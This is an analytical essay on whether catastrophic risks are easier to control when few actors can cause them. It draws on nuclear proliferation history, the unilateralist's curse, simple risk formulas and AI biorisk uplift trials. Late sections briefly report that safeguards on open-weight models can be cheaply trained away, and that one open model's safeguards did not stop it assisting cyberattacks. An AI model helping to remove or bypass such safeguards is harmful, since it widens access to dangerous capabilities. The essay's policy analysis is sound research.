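# How the number of decision-makers and the visibility of harm affect control of catastrophic risks

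## What makes a danger controllable

Controllability is how far deliberate action by governments, firms or others can keep a danger from causing catastrophe, whether or not anyone has taken that action. The danger from made-to-order DNA, for instance, is at least partly controllable, because the companies that make it could check each order for pieces of dangerous viruses. But it goes largely uncontrolled. In January 2026, Dario Amodei noted in *The Adolescence of Technology* that no US federal rule required these checks, and that 36 of 38 suppliers in an MIT study had filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza.

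Writers on dangerous technologies often argue that some are better governed than others because of features of the technologies themselves. On this account, a danger is easier to govern when few actors can cause it, its damage is plain to see, and there is time to respond. Harris gives one of the plainest versions of this argument in *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume on dual-use technologies (those with both beneficial and harmful uses). She ranks nuclear technology as the most governable of three technologies, followed by biology and then information technology. Nuclear technology is easier to govern, she argues, because its destructive potential was clear from the outset, national governments were the main actors, and the list of materials and suppliers was short. By her count, now about a decade old, 15 countries had plants for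 making the key nuclear materials, while export controls on biological weapons had to cover more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and about 15 billion devices were connected to the internet.

The features in this comparison vary together. Nuclear weapons have few makers, rare ingredients and spectacular effects, while cyber weapons have many makers, need no special ingredients and, when Harris wrote, had caused no direct deaths. Three cases that follow this pattern cannot show which feature matters, or whether all of them do, so it helps to examine each part of the claim separately.

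### The parts of the claim

Capable actors are the people, firms or states that could each cause the harm without anyone else's consent. Necessary parties are those who must agree to a limit for it to work. The two groups can be quite different. Rosenthal and Stern, in a chapter in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, point out that nuclear export controls work only if all relevant suppliers apply the same rules, since buyers will otherwise go to the supplier with the weakest conditions. Even a supplier that doesn't want a bomb is therefore a necessary party. Decision-maker concentration is the broader notion of how few people or bodies make the decisions that cause or prevent the harm.

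Visible damage is harm that the public and officials can see and recognise as harm. Observable activity is preparation or use of a technology that outsiders can detect, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Either can occur without the other, though people confuse them, probably because a nuclear explosion involves both. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret and that US officials said could have produced plutonium for weapons. The activity was observable, although the reactor had damaged nothing. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber, did visible damage with his bombs but, as Amodei recalls, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years.

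Visible damage can persuade voters and officials that a limit is worth its drawbacks, while observable activity lets them find out who is breaking the limit, ideally before anybody is hurt. Kaczynski's case also involves attribution, or tracing damage to its cause and to whoever is responsible.

A danger is also harder to control when detection lag, the interval between an act and its discovery by those who could respond, is long. Cyber weapons can have a long lag. Lin, in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, explains that the destructive part of such a weapon may not run until well after the break-in, and that a victim who notices the intruder usually cannot tell whether the purpose is espionage or sabotage. Even prompt discovery may come too late. A contagious pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people must organise vaccines and treatment across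 large populations.

Diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people, places or years. Lin gives the mild example of spam, where each recipient loses a few seconds and the sender makes some money. The total harm may be large, but no single victim has much reason to fight it.

### Why few states have the bomb

Fissile material can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split. Nuclear weapons use two kinds, highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues explain why neither occurs naturally in usable quantities. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb depends on; nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To make weapon-grade uranium, which is more than 90 per cent uranium-235, engineers have to use this small difference in weight to separate the isotopes over many stages,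 by pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers or spinning it in long chains of centrifuges. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 captures neutrons inside a reactor. The used fuel is highly radioactive, so workers must extract the plutonium by remote control behind thick concrete.

The Hiroshima bomb held only about 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but producing this material required large plants. President Truman said that building them had employed 125,000 people at its peak.

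Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts their combined total at about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. The United States and Russia hold almost 86 per cent of these.

However, more than nine actors could build nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that weapons-usable material was in more than 20 countries as of May 2022. According to Feiveson and colleagues, a country that enriches uranium for power stations could quickly convert the plant to make weapon-grade material. North Korea, one of the poorest states in the world, tested a bomb in 2006. Rosenthal and Stern conclude that most developed states have the means to acquire nuclear weapons. Physical difficulty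 prevents individuals and small groups from building a bomb, but it explains much less about why Japan or Germany doesn't have one.

### Who uses the argument

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone skilled enough to release a plague tends to have a career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. He quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned some 25 years earlier that newer technologies would need neither rare raw materials nor large facilities. Amodei fears that AI will give an expert's ability to people who have only the motive. He thinks the best objection is that such people may lack the patience for a process lasting months, but he finds it too flimsy to rely on.

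Others apply the argument to AI as a whole. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) holds that the large and growing number of independent developers makes coordination structurally harder than it was for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) treats AI and nuclear technology as similar in their consequences and identifies the speed of diffusion as the key difference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) deliberately takes nuclear arms control as its main model, while granting that no analogy fully captures AI. People thus draw on the same history both to support nuclear-style controls on AI and to argue that such controls will fail.

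The fullest survey of this literature is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, but excluded those that engaged too little with a nuclear case or made no recommendations. This left 43 works, which she sorted by the problem they address.

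Some studies examine the uncertain early years, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret but failed to keep out Soviet spies, and when the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Another group applies ideas such as deterrence and the control of scarce inputs to strategy between rival powers. A large body of work concerns international institutions and agreements, above all whether AI needs a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The rest covers safety regulation within countries, using nuclear plant regulators, liability rules and incident reporting as models. Hatz describes this last group as quite optimistic.

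The differences these authors repeatedly note between AI and nuclear technology correspond fairly closely to the factors above. Private industry leads AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear work. AI is software, hard to monitor, and advancing very fast. The world has no agreement about its risks comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. These authors don't list thinly spread harm, perhaps because people who start from the bomb have little reason to think of it.

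Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful without close similarity. It provides a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, warns of what will not work because the cases differ, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once took equally radical ones seriously. This seems right, though her selection rule favours authors who had already found a nuclear lesson worth drawing. However, the analogy's usefulness does not bear on the causal claim that having few actors made later nuclear agreements possible. The Baruch Plan can be an instructive failure whether or not that claim is true.

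### Why AI is harder to contain

*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticizes the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. It first notes that firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two. It also stresses distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. A nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can check whether uranium is being enriched to that level. They have no similar way to tell an AI system that helps a chemist find a drug from one that helps a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

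Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) puts more weight on how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every sector, so broadly restricting AI would cost far more. The paper adds that even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, so controls can focus on whether a state has one at all, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

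Commentators are most pessimistic about controlling copying. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can copy and run it. Once the parameters are public, according to Klyman and Piliero, very little can stop the model from spreading, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, written for Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) contrast this with fissile material, minute traces of which can reveal a secret programme. They write that AI, being intangible, is "difficult, if not impossible, to contain".

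Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has one fortunate similarity with nuclear weapons. Training it requires advanced chips, a finite physical input that few actors possess, and the United States and China hold more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Horowitz and Kahn deny that AI has any equivalent of plutonium. They argue that smugglers have moved restricted chips into China, competitors will catch up in time, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

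This dispute is partly about different targets. Chip controls might limit who can train frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, but they would do little to limit who can run a slightly older model that is free to download, as Klyman and Piliero concede. But Horowitz and Kahn's own facts weaken a simple version of the controllability claim. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one other company, ASML. That supply is narrower than the one Harris described for nuclear technology, where fewer than ten countries sold reactors and the equipment for making fissile material, yet the chips have leaked. Having few suppliers does not seem to be enough when the product is easy to hide and the demand is commercial.

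Afina and Lewis also argued in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, but some evidence now exists. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements by mid-2025 suggested that language models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. These figures come from a company reporting on its own field, and they concern a capability rather than an actual catastrophe.

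These critics doubt that AI can be contained, in the sense of being kept out of most people's hands, but none of them thinks AI is ungovernable. Containment is only one way to control a technology. Klyman and Piliero would restrain behaviour where they cannot restrain the technology, and cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyber operations. Horowitz and Kahn would strengthen the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications. Afina and Lewis also look to the regulation of medicines.

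### What one history can prove

This debate relies mainly on the example of nuclear weapons, but the lesson from it is less certain than it looks. Klyman and Piliero write that the global community managed to prevent the use and spread of nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, but it is harder to say whether that is because anyone prevented it.

As an illustration, if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, independently of other years, the probability of getting through 81 years without one would be $0.99^{81}$, or about 44 per cent. At a tenth of that annual risk, it would be about 92 per cent. Eighty-one years without nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, and we cannot tell from this record alone whether it reflects good control or a fair amount of luck. The near misses of the Cold War give some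 reason to take luck seriously. Hatz reports the same worry from within the literature, that historians of nuclear governance have a single case and no other history to compare it with.

The causal explanation also has a weak point. Harris treats the danger as clear from the outset, but a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, argues that there was no consensus about the threat when the weapon was new. Truman was only half persuaded that extraordinary measures were needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. If that is correct, the destruction of two cities did not fully convince the two leaders whose agreement mattered most.

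The spread of nuclear weapons is better evidence than their non-use, because each state's decision is roughly a separate case. In 1960 John F. Kennedy feared that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Today nine nations have nuclear weapons. South Africa dismantled the six it had built, and Libya gave up its programme in 2004. But Rosenthal and Stern credit some of this restraint to security alliances, export controls and sanctions. To that extent, the small number of nuclear states is a result of control, so it is not independent evidence that small numbers make control possible.

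## How many actors can cause the harm

Nuclear history cannot settle whether small numbers make a danger controllable, but elementary probability shows why they might. Suppose that each of $n$ capable actors causes a catastrophe in any given year with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for 81 years without nuclear war, with actors in place of years. If each actor's annual risk $p$ is 1 per cent, the total annual risk is 1 per cent for one actor, 8.6 per cent for nine and 63.4 per cent for 100. While the total is small, it is close to $n \times p$, where $n$ is the number of actors, so the care each actor takes matters about as much as how many there are. Nine actors with a risk of 0.1 per cent each have a slightly lower total risk than one actor at 1 per cent.

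### Consent and shared mistakes

How each actor makes decisions can matter more than the number of actors. Suppose a state can launch a weapon only if two officials agree, and each has a yearly probability $p$ of 1 per cent of wrongly wanting to launch. If they err independently, the chance that both err in a given year is $p^2$, or 0.01 per cent. But two officials who see the same intelligence and the same radar screen don't err independently. The last column below shows the case where, if one official is wrong, there is a 50 per cent chance that the other is too.

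| Number of actors | One person can act alone | Two must agree, independent errors | Two must agree, errors shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 8.6% | 0.09% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.0% | 39.4% |

If people make errors independently, a hundred actors who each need two people's consent are about as dangerous as one actor who needs one person's consent. Most of the benefit of requiring a second person disappears when the two tend to make the same mistake. The second person's consent is therefore worth much less if the first person appoints the second and can dismiss them.

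Correlation between separate actors has a different effect. If all nine states would err on the same occasions, the chance that at least one errs is 1 per cent rather than 8.6 per cent, but all nine then err together, which would almost never happen if they were independent. Whether this is better depends on whether the world could survive one failure but not nine. The formula leaves out the possibility that actors provoke one another, as when one state's attack brings retaliation.

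### Mistakes by people who mean well

This can happen without anyone having bad intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want to serve the common good and can each act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one example, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and releases them. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the more people make estimates, the further above the truth the most optimistic one tends to be. Bostrom et al. call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

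The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a clear historical case. Many people could have introduced them in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is harder to judge. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell no one, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat.

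In the formal version, an initiative has a true value $V^*$, and each of $N$ agents sees that value plus a random error. An agent acts if the estimate comes out positive. When $V^*$ is negative, the chance that a given agent wrongly acts is

$$p = 1-F(-V^*)$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no larger than $x$. The chance that somebody wrongly acts is then $1-(1-p)^N$, the formula from before. Take an initiative with a true value of −1 and errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A lone agent goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, at least one of four agents does so about 50 per cent of the time, and with twenty agents the figure is 97 per cent.

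Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The obvious one is for the agents to share their evidence and talk, but they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the evidence itself is dangerous to share. An agent who can't consult anybody can still reason that her choice only matters if everyone else has decided against acting, in which case she is probably too optimistic. She should therefore require a higher estimate before she acts. If the true values of initiatives also follow a normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. On these assumptions, four agents who use the higher threshold would carry out an initiative worth −1 only 9 per cent of the time. They would still carry out one worth +1 about 94 per cent of the time, compared with almost always without the higher threshold, so they would lose little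 by being cautious.

The remaining remedy is for agents to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even a rule that only the tallest person may act would remove the bias, since height has nothing to do with optimism, but a majority vote does better. For the initiative worth −1, at least one of five agents acting separately would go ahead 58 per cent of the time, while a majority of the five would vote for it only 3 per cent of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The suspension held until they agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar in February 1975.

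The opposite problem arises when any member of a group can block something good, because one member's mistake is enough to stop it. If five countries must all consent to a beneficial treaty, and each independently has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 58 per cent chance of failing. Requiring unanimous consent reduces risk only when doing nothing is the safe option.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that unilateral action has done a lot of good. It relies on a concession in the original paper, where Bostrom and colleagues consider how their principle would have fared in the past and admit that dissidents and mavericks began much of what we now recognise as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials who could have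 leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective.

Most of the admired cases of mavericks in science and politics would have been survivable if they had gone wrong. A mistaken leak or theory does limited damage and others can respond to it, but nobody can recall a self-spreading organism. The mavericks' good record is therefore weak evidence about irreversible harm.

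Another post on LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse affects agents who fail to allow for their own fallibility, and that people wrongly think it affects all agents. The threshold calculation supports this. But an agent has to know roughly how many others could act to set the threshold, and Thomas Austin presumably did not estimate how many other landowners could do what he did.

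### When destruction is easy

The curse concerns honest mistakes, and none of its remedies would restrain someone who wants the catastrophe. Such people are central to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. Bostrom considers it lucky that fissile material is so hard to make.

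His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim it is true.

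In Bostrom's argument, the harder a weapon is to use, the more destructive it must be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could release an agent that killed billions after a year's work, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, since only one team would have to succeed. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

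A world can still be vulnerable when few actors are able to cause the harm. Bostrom also describes a world in which only great powers can build nuclear weapons, but whichever strikes first escapes retaliation. During the Cold War, either superpower could retaliate after an attack because its submarines were nearly impossible to find, and this reduced the temptation to strike first. If submarines had been easy to track, two frightened governments might have been enough to cause a catastrophe. In the formula, $n$ would still have been 2, but incentives would have raised $p$.

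The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he had not yet seen data showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also worried about designing policy around very unlikely extreme cases. His demand for data is reasonable, though a trend in past harm would be a poor guide to a technology that does not yet exist. For biology and AI, there is now some direct evidence of what small groups can do, which is more useful than the thought experiment or Hanson's reply.

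### Sotos's estimate of how long we have

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, tries to put numbers on this kind of danger. He is a physician, and his larger purpose was to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations in the galaxy. He writes $E$ for the number of people, groups or states with the means to end civilisation, and $P$ for the yearly probability that any one of them uses it, whether from malice, illness or incompetence. The chance of surviving $y$ years is

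$$C(y)=(1-P)^{Ey}$$

This is the opening formula extended over time. Setting the chance of survival to one half gives a median survival time of about $0.7/(E \times P)$ years.

He puts $E$ at about 2 for nuclear weapons, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To roughly estimate how many people might be able to use some future biotechnology technique, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic methods published from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. If 10,000 people had the means, and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, civilisation would have a median of about 700 years left and a 1 per cent chance of ending within the first ten. With 180,000 people, the median would fall to about 39 years.

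These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Sotos holds $E$ constant in his main model, but he shows that if the number of capable people grew by 2 per cent a year, 700 years would become about 135. He also assumes that the first use always ends civilisation. If only one attempt in ten did so, the median time would be ten times as long, and the failed attempts would alarm governments into acting. He counts authors with relevant experience, but acknowledges that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He also assumes that these people could master a technique that no one has described.

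Sotos seems to be wrong that his figures are a best case. He writes that replacing the single value of $P$ with a range of values around the same average would shorten expected survival. This is correct if $P$ differs from person to person, because the most dangerous people then account for most of the risk. But if everybody has the same $P$ and we don't know what it is, the range lengthens expected survival. Suppose $P$ is equally likely to be zero or one in five million, which averages one in ten million. With 10,000 capable people, the chance of surviving 700 years is then about 62 per cent instead of 50, because in half the cases there was never any danger. Since nobody has measured $P$, this second kind of uncertainty is large.

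The model is useful because it multiplies the number of capable people, $E$, by how dangerous each one is, $P$. A thousand times more capable people has the same effect as making each a thousand times more dangerous, and it is hard to see what could make people a thousand times more careful to compensate. Bostrom suggests reducing $E$ directly in some cases. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that people would not need their own machines to make it. He thinks full protection against easy mass destruction would require constant surveillance of everyone. That would concentrate decision-making heavily in whoever ran the surveillance.

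### One person's decision

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, an extreme case of concentrated control. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an article for War on the Rocks, explains that the president can give the order from anywhere on Earth without anyone's agreement. An aide follows the president with a briefcase known as the football, and the president carries a card, known as the biscuit, that proves his or her identity.

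This arrangement lacks the second key in the first row of the table, although it looks like the safest possible by number of decision-makers, since only one person in the country can decide to start a nuclear war. Members of Congress have proposed a law limiting the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, because they think more than one person should make that decision, and Gibbons cites polling in which most Americans were uncomfortable with the present policy. The proposal concerns first use, where delay does little harm and a second opinion is most valuable. Retaliation is more difficult because missiles may arrive before a committee can meet, but that time pressure also makes a false alarm very dangerous.

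Britain's prime minister and France's president hold similar personal authority, while India and Pakistan formally give the decision to councils chaired by their prime ministers. It is hard to know how much protection a council gives. If its members depend on the chairman for their jobs, or have all heard the same briefing, the right-hand column of the table is a better guide than the middle one. Only the rules that governments have disclosed are known, and none has been tested in a nuclear exchange.

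Gibbons compares sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of people such as Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic. Each is one person deciding whether to release a model that others might later use to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, although they are not launching weapons that could kill millions within half an hour. She finds the analogy helpful because it draws attention to how much responsibility rests on single individuals.

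The comparison leaves out an important difference, that a few people's decision to release a dangerous AI model gives many others the ability to cause harm. Gibbons partly recognises this when she notes that the harm from AI comes later, through users. A president who launches a missile still controls the remaining weapons, but a company that releases a dangerous model gives the capability to its customers, or to everyone if it publishes the model's parameters. Several companies also face this choice at around the same time, like the twenty nations with the aerosols. Even if every chief executive is careful and public-spirited, the least cautious will tend to release first.

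Requiring a second person's approval inside each company would help with this, provided that person did not share the chief executive's incentives. It would not stop a rival whose directors all sincerely believe that the model is safe.

### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

The argument so far rests on the assumption that adding an actor leaves the others as dangerous as before. Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, rejected this assumption for nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that states go to war when they think they can win with tolerable losses. They cannot be sure of this against a nuclear-armed opponent, even one with a small force, because they cannot be certain of destroying all its weapons. He therefore expected nuclear states to be more cautious with one another than states with only conventional arms. Waltz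 wanted the weapons to spread gradually, so that governments would have time to get used to them.

If nine states each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a nuclear catastrophe, the formula gives a total yearly risk of 8.6 per cent, and adding a tenth state raises it to 9.6 per cent. For this effect to cancel the increase, the tenth state's arrival would have to lower the chance for each of the ten to about 0.9 per cent. That is conceivable between two hostile neighbours, but a new bomb in one region seems unlikely to have much effect on accidents in another. Waltz could reply that a slightly higher chance of nuclear war might be worth a large reduction in conventional wars.

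Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, answered Waltz in their 1995 book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*. He objected that military organisations with their own habits and interests handle the weapons, rather than governments acting as single rational minds. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it can build its own nuclear force. They may neglect the measures that would let their weapons survive a surprise attack, because such measures are expensive and unglamorous. They follow routines that stop working when circumstances change. Complicated systems with dangerous parts also have accidents that no one prepared for. Sagan expected some new nuclear states to have weaker civilian control and less money for safety than the superpowers had.

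Waltz and Sagan disagree mainly about $p$, and about whether leaders' fear of retaliation also influences the people who store, move and guard the weapons. The 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, fought a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, is consistent with both accounts. The fighting remained limited, as Waltz would expect, but the weapons had not prevented it. Sagan's argument seems stronger for accidents, because deterrence gives an adversary a reason not to attack but does not stop a switch from failing. Waltz's argument also depends on retaliation against a known enemy. It hardly applies to individuals with a pathogen or a copied AI model, who may be impossible to identify and may not care about surviving.

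### The bomb spread more slowly than forecasters feared

If a small number of capable actors is an advantage, it matters how long the number stays small. Forecasts of how nuclear weapons would spread were mostly wrong, though not all in the same direction. The table compares several of these forecasts, taken from Carl Robichaud's article in the magazine Asterisk, with what happened.

| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
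|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1949 | A Soviet bomb most likely by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest | The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 |
| Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, 1963 | Eight new nuclear states by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel | China and Israel had the bomb by 1973; India tested in 1974 and South Africa built weapons later |
| President Kennedy, March 1963 | 15 to 25 states with a military nuclear capability by the 1970s | Seven by the end of 1974 |
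| CIA, after India's test in 1974 | Ten more countries had the potential and the incentive | North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired weapons |

The United States was the only nuclear state in 1945. The Soviet Union became the second in 1949, and Britain, France and China brought the number to five by 1964. Israel built a weapon in 1967 and India tested one in 1974. The count has since grown by only two, because South Africa dismantled its weapons in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons that remained on their territory after the Soviet Union broke up.

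Robichaud thinks the early forecasters went wrong by treating the obstacles to building a bomb as technical. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make a bomb had yet resisted doing so, but many have since. About two dozen countries keep some of the means to build nuclear weapons as a hedge, and most countries that considered a bomb decided it was not worth having. Robichaud credits the same alliances, export controls and sanctions as Rosenthal and Stern, but also the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a growing view among governments that the weapons were of little use to them.

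The number of actors who have a dangerous capability can therefore stay well below the number who could acquire it. But this worked when the actors were fewer than 200 governments, which outsiders could protect, bribe or threaten, and when the weapon had almost no civilian market. Neither condition holds for AI. Companies earn money by selling access to it, and the people who could misuse it, such as biology students, are probably too numerous to be offered security guarantees.

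### What novices can do with AI help

The nearest thing to a measurement of $E$ for biology is the experiment in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

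The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These results are no evidence that the models helped, but they don't rule it out. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

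The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they had not specified beforehand, and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with language models also got further through the steps of the tasks on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 points the researchers monitored.

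Amodei reported a doubling or tripling, and the trial's range includes a doubling but ends just short of a tripling. However, Anthropic may have tested different people on different tasks. The effect is much larger on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, with the odds of a correct answer about four times as high. The gap between the two studies suggests that much of the difficulty is in handling materials, which a chatbot cannot do for the user. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

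Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and it could mislead in either direction. The trial may overstate what novices could do in secret, because it provided an equipped laboratory and materials that they would otherwise have to find, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. It may also understate how much language models can help. 40 per cent of the participants who had them never uploaded an image for the model to examine, more determined users would probably get more out of them, and the models are now more than a year old. The trial also tested only novices, while Amodei's concern extends to people with some training who lack one or two particular skills. For policy, I take from this that there had probably been no very large increase by the summer of 2025 in the number of people able to make a dangerous virus, but one trial of this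 size could easily miss a moderate increase.

### How soon open models catch up

With AI, the ability to cause harm stays concentrated for as long as the leading companies' models can do things that freely available models can't. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured this gap for Epoch AI, a research organisation, using an index that combines many tests of ability. They found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The difference was 8 points on the index, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, and its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the change since October 2025 as a slight widening.

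Other measurements give longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on computer security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up on this measure, while on Epoch's they were falling slightly further behind. AISI's broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to estimate a lag of four to eight months, and also finds that the gap has narrowed over two years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture.

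The shorter figures may be too short, because developers can train on public tests, or on material resembling them, which makes a model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. Its author cautions that the data are imperfect. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, the four-month gap would become nearly eight months.

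The gap may also be greater for the most dangerous skills. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was the best open-weight model yet on offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American systems. It failed the hardest levels of a test of exploiting software flaws. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with the attacks it was capable of.

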